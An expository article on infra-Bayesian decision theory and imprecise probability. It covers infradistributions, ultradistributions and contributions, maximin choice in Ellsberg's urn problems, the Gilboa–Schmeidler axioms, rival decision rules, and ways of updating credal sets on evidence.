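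If this difference can be arbitrarily large, no offset works and we leave m out. Setting f = 0 shows that b is at least 0, and setting f = 1 shows that λ + b is at least 1. At each point on the graph of a concave function, a flat surface touches the graph and never goes below it. Each such surface corresponds to one of the pairs we collected, so the minimum over those pairs equals E(f). This construction is called the Legendre–Fenchel transform.

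If E is the lower expectation of a credal set, b is either 0 or infinite. For a distribution m in the credal set, E(f) − m(f) is never positive and equals 0 when f = 0, so b = 0. For any other measure m, the difference is positive for some payoff function, and multiplying that function by a large number makes the difference as large as we like, so b is infinite. The construction therefore keeps only the members of the credal set, with offsets of 0 or more.

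### Four classes of infradistribution

Kosoy and Appel classify infradistributions by the scales and offsets of their minimal points. Each class also has a rule for how changing the payoffs changes the lowest value. In the table, k is any nonnegative number and c is any constant.

| Class | Every minimal point has | Rule for the lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | E_H(kf) = kE_H(f) |
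| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | E_H(1 + kf) = 1 − k + kE_H(1 + f) |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | E_H(f + c) = E_H(f) + c |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | E_H(kf + c) = kE_H(f) + c |

The two-urn example is cohomogeneous, since its scales are 1 and 1/2 and its offsets are 0 and 1/2. In general, we can read a minimal point of a cohomogeneous infradistribution as a draw that goes ahead with probability λ; otherwise the agent receives 1. The pair of distributions with offsets of 0 and 0.2 is C-additive, so the draw always goes ahead, but the agent gets a bonus of 0.2 if the distribution with that offset is correct.

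Homogeneous infradistributions are harder to interpret because their scales can exceed 1, and a scale above 1 can't be the probability that a draw goes ahead. Without offsets, normalisation requires every scale to be at least 1, and any homogeneous infradistribution that isn't crisp has a minimal point with a scale above 1. For example, dividing measures with totals of 1/2 and 3/4 by 1/2 gives scales of 1 and 3/2.

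Any two of the conditions b = 0, λ + b = 1 and λ = 1 imply the third, so an infradistribution that belongs to two of the first three classes is crisp. The minimal points of a crisp infradistribution are ordinary probability distributions with no offset, and they form a credal set. A bet's lowest expected value over this set is therefore Walley's lower prevision. A crisp infradistribution is called sharp if its credal set consists of all distributions over a certain set of states. The value of a bet is then its worst payoff in that set of states. For example, an agent that knew only that an urn's balls were black or yellow would have a sharp infradistribution.

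### Ultradistributions as optimism

Kosoy and Appel first defined ultradistributions as the optimistic counterpart of infradistributions, without yet having a use for them. An ultradistribution in this sense is a set U of pairs (m, b) in which b is at most 0, and its value for a payoff function is the highest that any pair gives:

E_U(f) = the maximum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in U.

The other conditions change to match. Lowering an offset never raises a maximum, so the set also contains every pair obtained by lowering a member's offset. The maximal points, whose offsets cannot go any higher, determine the highest value. This value is a convex function of the payoffs instead of a concave one, so the inequality for mixed bets is reversed. Normalisation still requires the constant payoffs 0 and 1 to have values 0 and 1.

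For a credal set C, the infradistribution contains every pair (p, b) with p in C and b ≥ 0, and the ultradistribution contains those with p in C and b ≤ 0. The lowest value in the first set and the highest value in the second both occur at b = 0, so they depend only on the distributions in C. For the urn of unknown composition, the bet that pays 0, 3 or 6 is worth its lower expectation, 2, under the infradistribution and its upper expectation, 4, under the ultradistribution, even though the agent has the same evidence about the urn in both cases.

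The conversion is the sign change that links lower and upper expectations:

E_U(f) = −E_H(−f).

For infradistributions that aren't crisp, this formula may give a result that isn't normalised. For example, if the scales are 1 and 3/2 and the offsets are zero, a guaranteed loss of 1 has a lowest value of −3/2, so the formula gives a guaranteed payoff of 1 a value of 3/2 rather than 1.

### Contributions and losses

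In 2021 Kosoy and Appel used ultradistributions for a different purpose in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a decision theory for agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical universe. They applied ultradistributions to losses and described this choice as purely notational. Appel first wrote most of the proofs for infradistributions and then converted them.

The basic object in this version is a contribution, a measure whose total is at most 1. A homogeneous ultradistribution is a set Θ of contributions that meets three conditions:

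- Θ is closed and convex.
- Θ is downward closed, which means that reducing any of the numbers in a member, without going below 0, gives another member.
- At least one member is a full probability distribution, with a total of exactly 1.

The value of an ultradistribution Θ for a loss function L is the maximum of θ(L) over all θ in Θ, where θ(L) is the sum of the losses, each multiplied by the number θ assigns to that outcome. A set that meets the first two conditions but contains no full distribution is only a homogeneous ultracontribution. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses the newer name "supracontribution" for a closed, convex and downward-closed set that contains the zero contribution.

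Downward closure has the same purpose as upper completeness. When losses are never negative, removing some of a contribution's mass can't increase its expected loss, so including the smaller contributions doesn't change the maximum expected loss. To turn a credal set into a homogeneous ultradistribution, we add every contribution that lies below one of its members. For the urn of unknown composition, the result contains every contribution that assigns at most 1/3 to red and at most 2/3 to black and yellow combined.

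We can now convert losses into utilities. Suppose utilities u lie between 0 and 1, and let L = 1 − u, so that the best outcome has a loss of 0. (This is the negative of the utility with 1 added to keep losses from being negative.) Write θ(1) for the total of a contribution θ. Then

θ(L) = θ(1) − θ(u),

and subtracting both sides from 1 gives

1 − θ(L) = θ(u) + (1 − θ(1)).

The right-hand side is the value that the a-measure with measure θ and offset 1 − θ(1) gives to u. The offset is the contribution's missing mass multiplied by 1, the highest possible utility. The contribution with the largest expected loss gives the smallest value on the right, so

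1 − (maximum expected loss) = (minimum utility, with missing mass counted as the best outcome).

As a check, suppose two states have losses of 1 and 0.5, and the contributions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.7) generate the set. Their expected losses are 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55, so the maximum is 0.8. The utilities are one minus the losses, or 0 and 0.5. The first contribution has no missing mass and gives a utility of 0.2. The second gives 0.35, plus 0.1 for its missing mass, for a total of 0.45. The minimum utility is therefore 0.2, which equals 1 − 0.8.

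Since each of these a-measures has a scale of θ(1) and an offset of 1 − θ(1), they satisfy λ + b = 1. A homogeneous ultradistribution for losses is therefore equivalent to a cohomogeneous infradistribution for utilities. This also explains the odd-looking rule for cohomogeneous infradistributions in the table. If we put −L in place of f, the rule becomes

1 − E_H(1 − kL) = k(1 − E_H(1 − L)).

Both sides are now maximum losses, and the equation says simply that multiplying all the losses by k multiplies the maximum loss by k.

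The prefix "ultra" means that the agent takes a maximum, but whether it assumes the best or the worst depends on what it is maximising. In the original use, the function is a utility, so the agent assumes the best. In the later use, the function is a loss, so the agent assumes the worst, as it would with the corresponding infradistribution.

### What missing mass means

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* interprets missing mass as the probability of a logical contradiction. One of its examples is counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The loss is 0 for gaining $10,000, about 0.99 for gaining nothing and 1 for losing $100.

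The agent's hypothesis leaves the prediction open, so we consider both predictions for each policy. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay. If the predictor expects this, the agent loses $100 on heads and gains $10,000 on tails, for an expected loss of 0.5. If the predictor expects a refusal, the agent gets nothing on tails. On heads the agent pays, which contradicts the prediction, so the 1/2 probability of heads disappears. This leaves a contribution with a total of 1/2 and an expected loss of about 0.495. The maximum expected loss for this policy is therefore 0.5.

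If an agent's policy is to refuse to pay and the predictor expects this, the agent gets nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails, and its expected loss is about 0.99. If the predictor instead expects payment, the agent gains $10,000 on tails and contradicts the prediction on heads, so its expected loss is 0. The maximum expected loss from refusing is therefore about 0.99, and the agent does better to pay.

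The result depends on treating a contradiction as the best outcome. If the missing half counted as a loss of 1, paying would have a maximum loss of about 0.995, in a case where a perfect predictor had made a mistake. Refusing would still have a maximum loss of 0.99, so the agent would refuse. When missing mass has no loss, contradictory cases can't make a policy look worse.

### Fuzzy sets of distributions

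A credal set can naturally be interpreted as the claim that the true distribution is one of its members. It is less clear how to interpret an infradistribution that isn't crisp. Kosoy starts from the guarantees that each gives about expected utility. If the true distribution belongs to a credal set, the agent's expected utility is at least the lower expectation, and if it doesn't, there is no guarantee. For an infradistribution that isn't crisp, the strength of the guarantee varies with the true distribution. Kosoy therefore suggests thinking of such an infradistribution as a fuzzy set, to which things can belong to a greater or lesser degree. A set that isn't fuzzy is usually called "crisp".

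For sets of contributions, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives an exact definition. The degree to which a distribution μ belongs to Θ is the largest number p, between 0 and 1, for which the contribution pμ is in Θ. If M is the maximum expected loss over Θ, then p × E_μ(L) is at most M. When p is positive, this means that

E_μ(L) ≤ M / p.

Full membership guarantees an expected loss of at most M. A membership of 1/2 guarantees only 2M, and a membership of 0 guarantees nothing.

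In the example of the two urns with the possible cancellation, the contributions are (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/6, 0, 1/3), so the urn with 60 black balls has a membership of 1 and the urn with 60 yellow balls has a membership of 1/2. If a share s of the 60 balls is black, the membership is 1/(2 − s), which is 2/3 for an even split. A bet on black has a loss of 0 if it wins and 1 otherwise, and its maximum expected loss over the set is 1/2. The expected loss for the evenly split urn is therefore guaranteed to be at most 3/4, and its actual value is 2/3.

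For a credal set, this definition doesn't quite reduce to ordinary membership. A distribution that gives red a probability of 1/2 and the other colours 1/4 each is not in the credal set for the urn of unknown composition. But two-thirds of it is (1/3, 1/6, 1/6), which lies below a member of that set, so its degree of membership is 2/3. The bound still holds, so the expected loss under this distribution is at most one and a half times the maximum over the credal set. Because losses can't be negative, a credal set bounds the expected loss even under some of the distributions it excludes.

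A contribution can also be thought of as a probability distribution with a weight equal to the contribution's total. A commenter on *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* noted that Halpern and Samantha Leung had already studied weighted distributions, and asked whether their decision rule was the same as the infra-Bayesian one. Kosoy replied that it was different. Halpern and Leung minimise weighted expected regret, which compares the agent's result with the best it could have achieved, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule is a weighted form of maximin.

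## How should an agent choose when it has a set of probabilities?

An agent with one distribution can choose the option with the highest expected utility. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected utilities, and the agent needs a further rule when the ranges overlap. Under maximin, the agent considers only the bottom of each range, called the lower expectation, and chooses the option for which it is highest. The same rule is called minimax when applied to losses.

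Infra-Bayesianism uses the maximin rule, which economists have studied closely. Much of their interest comes from a pair of choices that Ellsberg thought reasonable. Maximin recommends both choices, but no single prior can explain the pair.

### Ellsberg's two choices

The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and t is again the probability of black. Ellsberg asked people to choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on "red or yellow". All four bets have the same prize, so we can give winning a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0.

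| Bet | Expected utility | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | t | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − t | 1/3 |

A maximin agent chooses red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, which are the two bets with known chances of winning.

Suppose an agent with a single prior strictly prefers the same two bets. The first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red) and contradicts the first. A prior over the possible compositions of the urn doesn't remove the contradiction, because it averages out to one value of P(black), which would have to satisfy both inequalities. Risk aversion doesn't remove it either, since every bet has the same two outcomes. A Bayesian can make these choices only by being indifferent between the bets in each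 pair, which requires P(black) = 1/3.

Both bets in the first pair pay nothing on yellow, and both bets in the second pay 1. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, an agent should disregard any state in which its options pay the same, and without yellow the two choices are identical. A maximin agent can't disregard yellow, because adding a prize for yellow makes the expected payoff of the bet on red depend on t and removes that dependence from the bet on black.

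### How many people choose this way?

Many researchers have since run Ellsberg's thought experiment in the laboratory. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, collected 40 studies that used either this urn or Ellsberg's two-colour design. On average, 56.6% of subjects were averse to ambiguity, though the figure ranged from 8% to 93% across studies. Among studies that distinguished a strict preference from tie-breaking, the average was 51.2%.

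The usual design of Ellsberg experiments may fail to detect a maximin agent's aversion to ambiguity. To save money, experimenters often ask for both of Ellsberg's choices and toss a coin to decide which one to pay out. A subject who picks red and then "black or yellow" has a 1/2 chance of winning, whatever colour comes up. So does a subject who picks black and then "red or yellow". A maximin agent that considers the two choices together is therefore indifferent between these pairs.

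Oechssler and Roomets avoided this by asking each student for one decision. Their urn had 30 marbles, of which 9 or 11 were green and the rest yellow or blue. Rubber balls bouncing down a board of nails determined how many were yellow and how many were blue. The students had hammered in the nails themselves, so not even the experimenters knew what mixture to expect. With 9 green marbles, someone who considered yellow and blue equally likely would expect 10.5 of each and bet on one of them, so a bet on green revealed a strict preference for known odds. About 40% of the students avoided ambiguity and about 25% sought it out. The results were similar when a person determined the mixture, which suggests that distrust of the experimenter is not the main reason people avoid ambiguity. *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* (Li, Fairley and Fenneman, 2024) compared four ways of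 filling an ambiguous urn and found no significant differences in 233 students' attitudes to ambiguity.

Other experiments measure how strong the aversion is. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three states. One state had a probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, as in the urn. A model that weights the best and worst cases explained the choices of 42.9% of subjects better than a single uniform prior, which did better for 44.8%. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above 1/2. Most subjects were therefore much less cautious than an agent that uses maximin with every distribution the instructions allowed, which would have a weight of 1.

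Some people avoid ambiguity even when maximin favours it. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2022) reports that 55% of a representative sample of 708 Americans preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had a higher chance of winning. An ambiguous bet can have a guaranteed minimum chance of winning. For example, if an urn holds only black and yellow balls, two draws with replacement give the same colour with a probability of at least 1/2, whatever the proportions. If one bet is better than another under every distribution in a credal set, its lower expectation is also higher, so no credal set can explain these subjects' choices. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity itself, and not only the bad outcomes it might conceal.

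### The axioms behind maximin

Ellsberg claimed that his pattern of choices is reasonable, and counting the people who choose that way cannot settle whether it is. Another approach is to ask which principles of rational choice a maximin agent keeps and which it gives up. Gilboa and Schmeidler answered this question in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in 1989.

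They consider acts, which give the agent a lottery with known probabilities in each state. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. Mixing two acts in equal parts means that, whatever the state, a fair coin decides which act's lottery the agent receives. Other proportions work in the same way with a biased coin. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms are:

- **Order.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
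- **Certainty-independence.** The agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f and a constant act to the same mixture of g and that constant act.
- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- **Monotonicity.** If f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
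- **Non-degeneracy.** The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when the agent ranks acts by their lower expected utility for some utility function and some credal set. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. With the sixth axiom, the credal set is unique too.

The proof uses the result that any rule with the four properties of a lower expectation comes from one credal set. Among constant acts, certainty-independence is the same as the ordinary independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the utility function. The value L(f) of an act f is the utility of a constant act that the agent considers equally good. L is monotone because the agent's preferences are, and certainty-independence gives the rules for scaling and adding constants.

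We still have to show that L is superadditive. Suppose f and g both have the value v. By uncertainty aversion, their equal mixture is worth at least v, so the scaling rule gives L(f + g) ≥ 2v. If g is worth less than f, we can add a constant to g to make the values equal, apply the same argument and then subtract the constant. L therefore has all four properties and is the lower expectation of a credal set.

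Expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which allows mixing with any act, not only constant ones. A maximin agent violates it, as the urn example shows. The agent is indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on yellow, since both have a lower expectation of 0. But the two bets together have an expectation of 2/3 for every t, so an equal mixture of them has an expectation of 1/3 for every t. The agent prefers the mixture to either bet because it hedges against the uncertainty about t.

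Hedging can also reverse a preference. The agent prefers the bet on red to the bet on black. But an equal mixture of red and yellow has a lower expectation of 1/6, and an equal mixture of black and yellow has a lower expectation of 1/3, so the agent prefers the mixture with black. These mixtures are Ellsberg's second pair of bets with half the chance of winning. Mixing with a constant act can't cause such a reversal, because a constant act's payoff is the same for every t and offsets nothing. Gilboa and Schmeidler think certainty-independence is also easier to accept because mixing an act with a constant is easier to imagine than mixing it with an arbitrary act.

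In 1961 the statistician Howard Raiffa used hedging to argue against Ellsberg. Someone who is free to bet on either black or yellow can toss a coin to choose the colour, and then has a 1/3 chance of winning no matter what the urn contains, so betting on red is no better. The argument doesn't work when only black is on offer, as in Ellsberg's first pair, but it shows that an agent can sometimes avoid ambiguity without giving anything up.

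The plan's value also changes once the coin is tossed. Before the toss, the plan is worth 1/3. If the coin lands on black, the agent holds an ordinary bet on black with a lower expectation of 0, and would give it up for any positive sum, however small. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's acts, the coin toss comes after the draw from the urn, so this problem doesn't arise. People seem to differ in how they treat such cases. The experiments in *Randomize at your own Risk* suggest that when a random device selects which choice to pay, about half of ambiguity-averse subjects combine all their choices into one problem, and half consider each choice separately.

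### The prior behind a maximin choice

For a decision with more options, suppose the agent can choose one of the following:

- **Black** pays 18 if the ball is black. Its expected utility is 18t, which ranges from 0 to 12.
- **Yellow** pays 9 if the ball is yellow. Its expected utility is 6 − 9t, which ranges from 0 to 6.
- **Red** pays 6 if the ball is red. Its expected utility is 2.
- **Cash** pays 3 for certain.

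Maximin recommends Cash, but no Bayesian would take it. If t = 2/9 (20 black balls and 40 yellow), Black and Yellow are each worth 4. For any other t, one of them is worth more than 4.

The disagreement disappears if the agent can randomise. Choosing Black with probability 1/3 and Yellow with probability 2/3 has an expected utility of

(1/3 × 18t) + 2/3 × (6 − 9t) = 6t + 4 − 6t = 4

for every t. This is now the maximin choice. A Bayesian who is certain that t = 2/9 can't do better, so for that prior it is an optimal choice as well. The distribution with t = 2/9 is called the least favourable prior, because it makes the agent's best option worth as little as possible.

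The example illustrates von Neumann's minimax theorem. If the agent has finitely many options and can choose between them at random, and C is a credal set, then

the maximum over a of (the minimum over p in C of E_p(a)) = the minimum over p in C of (the maximum over a of E_p(a)),

where a can be any option or random mixture of options. Call this common value v. Let a* be a maximin choice and p* a least favourable prior. The expected utility of a* is at least v under every distribution in C, including p*. But under p* no option is worth more than v. So a* is worth exactly v under p*, and nothing beats it.

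The theorem also needs C to be convex. In the earlier example, an informant said that t is either at most 1/6 or at least 1/2. The random choice between Black and Yellow is still the maximin choice, but t = 2/9 is no longer in the set. Under every distribution that remains, either Black or Yellow is worth at least 4.5, so the random choice isn't optimal under any of them. It is optimal only for a prior that is in the convex hull of C but not in C itself.

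A maximin agent therefore does not just act like a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior, because the least favourable prior depends on the decision. Suppose we cut the prize by a tenth on the two Ellsberg bets with known odds, so that red is worth 0.3 and "black or yellow" is worth 0.6. Both values still exceed the lower expectations of the alternatives, 0 and 1/3, so the agent chooses as before. But the first choice is optimal for a Bayesian only if t is at most 0.3, and the second only if t is at least 0.4. No value of t meets both conditions, so an observer who saw both choices could tell this agent from a Bayesian, but one who saw only one of them could not.

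### Rival rules

An agent with a credal set can use decision rules other than maximin. The table shows what the main alternatives recommend when the agent must choose Black, Yellow, Red or Cash and can't randomise.

| Rule | Options it allows | Does it rank every pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Cash | Yes |
| E-admissibility | Black, Yellow | No |
| Maximality | Black, Yellow, Cash | No |
| Bewley's unanimity rule | Depends on the status quo | No |
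| Hurwicz's weighting | Black or Cash, depending on the weight | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Black | Yes, for a given menu |

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Yellow is best when t is below 2/9 and Black is best when t is above 2/9, so both are admissible. Cash is never best, so Levi's rule excludes it, although maximin recommends it. Levi let the agent apply a further test to the admissible options, and maximin can serve as that test. For Ellsberg's bets, E-admissibility alone allows either option in each pair, and maximin then selects the options people usually choose.

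Walley's rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under every distribution. Cash beats Red in this way, so Red is excluded. Cash is still allowed, because Black is worth less than Cash if the urn has no black balls, and Yellow is worth less if it has no yellow ones. This is so even though no distribution makes Cash the best option. A random choice between Black and Yellow would exclude Cash, since it is worth 4, more than Cash, under every distribution. In general, if the agent can randomise freely, the minimax theorem implies that the two rules allow the same options.

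E-admissibility can give different answers for a set and its convex hull. If the cash payment were 4.2, it would be the best option for values of t between 0.2 and about 0.23. The informant has ruled these values out, but the convex hull includes them again, so the payment is E-admissible for the hull and not for the original set.

The economist Truman Bewley compared options in the same way as Walley but added a role for the status quo. An agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every distribution in the agent's set, and it gives up what it holds only for something it prefers. If it holds Red, it will exchange it for Cash. If it holds Yellow, it will keep it, because no other option is better under every distribution. This agent has no preference in either of Ellsberg's pairs. Bewley's rule keeps the full independence axiom but drops the requirement that an agent can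 compare any two acts. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep that requirement and weaken independence instead.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism. With a weight α between 0 and 1, an option's score is

α × (lower expectation) + (1 − α) × (upper expectation).

Black scores 12(1 − α) and Cash always scores 3, so the agent takes Black if α is below 3/4 and Cash if α is above 3/4. With α = 1, the rule is maximin. The rule gives a definite answer, but the agent needs a reason for its choice of α, and evidence about the urn can't provide one.

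Minimax regret, which Savage suggested, compares each option with the best one available. If t = 0, the best option is Yellow, worth 6, so Black has a regret of 6. If t = 2/3, the best is Black, worth 12, so Cash has a regret of 9. The largest regret for each option occurs at one end of the set, and is 6 for Black, 12 for Yellow, 10 for Red and 9 for Cash. The agent chooses Black because its largest regret is the smallest of the four.

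A drawback of minimax regret is that an option the agent doesn't choose can affect its decision. Suppose the prize for Yellow rises from 9 to 15, so that Yellow is worth 10 when t = 0. Black's largest regret is now 10, while Cash's is still 9, so the agent switches from Black to Cash, although neither has changed. This can't happen under maximin, because an option's lower expectation doesn't depend on the alternatives.

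*Weighted sets of probabilities and minimax weighted expected regret* (Halpern, 2015) multiplies the regret under each distribution by a weight for that distribution's significance. With the original prizes, suppose the weight falls steadily from 1 at t = 0 to 1/2 at t = 2/3. The largest weighted regret is then 4.5 for Cash and 6 for Black, so the agent takes Cash.

In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Seamus Bradley argues that it isn't a defect for a rule to leave options unranked. His main application is climate policy, where he thinks weak evidence often can't identify the best course of action. Rationality may only rule some options out, and a rule that always picks a single option can make the evidence look stronger than it is. But an agent still has to act, and a series of arbitrary choices among the permitted options can leave it worse off than it needed to be. Maximin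 avoids arbitrary choices except in ties, but it judges each option only by its worst case.

### Is maximin too cautious?

Critics of maximin usually object that it ignores every distribution except the worst. If we multiply the prize for Black by a million, the expected utility of that bet ranges from 0 to 12 million. The lower expectation is still 0, so a maximin agent still prefers 3 in cash, even if every composition of the urn except one makes Black enormously valuable. Outside the laboratory, evidence seldom excludes every distribution under which an action ends in disaster. An agent that kept all of these distributions in its set might avoid even ordinary actions, such as leaving the house.

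One reply is that the credal set needs to contain only the distributions that the agent takes seriously. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set comes from the agent's preferences, and the axioms don't require it to include every distribution that the evidence allows. The agent might think it far-fetched that fewer than 20 of the 60 balls are black, or that fewer than 20 are yellow. Then t ranges from 2/9 to 4/9, and Black has a lower expectation of 4. Maximin now recommends Black over Cash, and the difference is much larger with the larger prize.

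For this urn, narrowing the set has the same effect as Hurwicz's weighting. With the original set and α = 2/3, Black scores 4 and Yellow scores 2, which are their lower expectations over the narrower set. In general, if α is at least 1/2, the Hurwicz score is the lower expectation over values of t from 2(1 − α)/3 to 2α/3. This holds because the urn's set is a line segment, and it may not hold for other sets. The equivalence also allows another reading of the results of Dembo and colleagues. A weight just above 1/2 is equally consistent with a maximin agent that considers only values of t close to 1/3, even though such a weight seems far from maximin.

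With this reply, the credal set reflects how much uncertainty the agent is willing to tolerate as well as what the evidence leaves open, which is all it was supposed to represent. Two people with the same evidence and different sets may disagree about the urn, or they may just differ in how much uncertainty they tolerate. And someone who finds it hard to justify a probability of 0.75 over 0.7497 will find it no easier to justify drawing the line at 20 balls instead of 19.

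In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that in infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, and the agent has an ordinary prior over the hypotheses. The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages these worst cases, weighted by the prior.

Suppose an agent can stay at home, with a utility of 0, or go out to collect a prize. Under an ordinary hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.999, going out has a lower expectation of 9. Under the other, anything at all may happen to someone who goes out, including a disaster with a utility of −1,000. If the agent put both hypotheses into one credal set, the lower expectation of going out would be −1,000 and the agent would stay at home. With the prior, going out is worth

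0.999 × 9 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 7.991,

so the agent goes. A third hypothesis, in which disaster strikes whatever the agent does, would lower the value of both options by the same amount and make no difference to the choice.

This answer resembles the first. Averaging the lower expectations is equivalent to mixing the two sets, so the agent still acts on a single credal set. If the disaster has probability zero under the ordinary hypothesis, it has probability at most 0.001 under every distribution in the mixed set. The prior still excludes the extreme distributions, but in a principled way, because the agent can say how much weight each hypothesis has.

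Like any expected utility maximiser, the agent will still stay at home if the disaster is bad enough. If the disaster has a utility of −10,000, going out is worth about −1. The agent must also justify the probability of 0.001, although it turned to credal sets because it couldn't justify exact probabilities. If it can say only that the second hypothesis has a probability between 0.001 and 0.01, the worst case uses 0.01. Going out is then worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −1.09, even with the original disaster utility of −1,000, so the agent stays at home.

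## How is a credal set updated on evidence?

An agent with one distribution updates it by Bayes' rule. An agent with a credal set can apply the same rule to every distribution in the set, and this is one of the most widely used methods. The main alternative keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence its highest probability, then updates those by Bayes' rule. In the urn example, the two methods can lead a maximin agent to opposite bets. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, warn that no single operation should count as "the" update of an imprecise model.

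### Conditioning every distribution

Prior-by-prior conditioning replaces each distribution in the credal set with its conditional distribution, given the observed event. Economists usually call it full Bayesian updating. Suppose someone draws a ball from the urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, and reports that it isn't yellow. If t is the probability of black, the report had a probability of 1/3 + t, so

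P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + t) = 1 / (1 + 3t),

P(black | not yellow) = t / (1/3 + t) = 3t / (1 + 3t).

As t goes from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3. Red had a probability of exactly 1/3 before the report, but now it can have any probability from 1/3 to 1, because the agent doesn't know how many yellow balls the report has ruled out. The probability stays at 1/3 if the urn has no yellow balls, since the report then rules nothing out, and it rises to 1 if the urn has no black balls, since the ball must then be red.

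When the credal set has only one member, this is Bayes' rule. For t = 2/9, the formula gives red a probability of 3/5, the same as for the urn known to hold 20 black balls and 40 yellow.

If every member gives the event a positive probability, the updated set is again a credal set. Conditioning a mixture of two distributions gives a mixture of the two conditioned distributions, usually with different weights, so the set stays convex. Conditioning the extreme points is therefore enough to determine the updated set. Statisticians who can't settle on a prior use the same procedure, which *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes as turning one "envelope" of distributions into another.

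For some credal sets there is a quicker method that needs only the bounds on events. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, give a formula due to Fagin and Halpern:

lower(A | E) = lower(A and E) / (lower(A and E) + upper(E without A)).

For red, the formula gives (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3) = 1/3, as before. It is exact when a single member of the set gives "A and E" its lowest probability and "E without A" its highest. In the urn, the member with t = 2/3 does both.

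Suppose an agent learns that the spinner with sectors of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 didn't land on label 3. If the labels could be in any order, the lower probability of label 1 is now 1/4, reached when label 1 has the 1/6 sector and label 2 has the 1/2 sector. If the labels run clockwise, that arrangement is impossible and the lower probability is 1/3. The formula gives 1/4 in both cases, which is too low in the second, because the two credal sets have the same bounds on every event. An agent that will have to update should therefore keep the credal set itself, not just its bounds.

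### The generalised Bayes rule

Walley arrived at the same update through prices. Write 1_E for the payoff function that pays 1 if the event E occurs and 0 otherwise. By the generalised Bayes rule, the conditional lower expectation of f given E is the number c for which

lower(1_E × (f − c)) = 0.

The function inside the brackets describes a bet in which the agent buys f for c and gets its money back if E does not occur.

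If a bet pays 1 for red and E is "not yellow", the called-off bet pays 1 − c for red, −c for black and nothing for yellow, so its expected value is (1 − c)/3 − ct. For any positive c, this is lowest at t = 2/3, where it equals 1/3 − c. It is zero when c = 1/3, which is the lower end of the range we found by conditioning each distribution. For a bet on black, the expected value is (1 − c)t − c/3. For c between 0 and 1, this is lowest at t = 0, where it equals −c/3, so the solution is c = 0.

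The two methods agree whenever E has a positive lower probability. If the lowest value of the called-off bet is 0, then E_p(1_E × f) is at least c × p(E) for every p in the set, and equal to it for at least one. Dividing by p(E) shows that c is the smallest conditional expectation of f given E across the set. With a single distribution, the equation becomes E(1_E × f) = c × P(E), which is Bayes' rule.

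The rule is justified because any other number would conflict with prices the agent has already accepted. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, define the conditional lower expectation as the highest price the agent would pay for f if it learned only that E had occurred. Suppose the agent at the urn sets this price at 0.2 for the bet on red. It then isn't willing to pay 0.3 after learning only that the ball isn't yellow. But a called-off bet at 0.3 has a lower expectation of about 0.03 today, so the agent should accept it. If the agent instead sets its price at 0.5, it has agreed to pay 0.4 if the ball isn't yellow. But a called-off bet at 0.4 has a lower expectation of about −0.07, so the agent would want compensation for taking it. Only a price of 1/3 avoids both conflicts.

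This argument is about prices the agent quotes before it learns anything. To get an updating rule from it, we must also assume that the agent will keep those prices once E has occurred.

Lecture notes from NC State give a simpler consistency test: if an agent would pay more for a bet after every possible observation than it would pay now, then it is offering too little now. Prior-by-prior conditioning always passes this test. Some distribution p in the credal set gives the bet f its lowest expected value. That value is an average of the conditional expected values of f under p, so after at least one possible observation, the expected value of f under p is no higher than it is now. The lower expectation after that observation therefore can't be higher than the present one.

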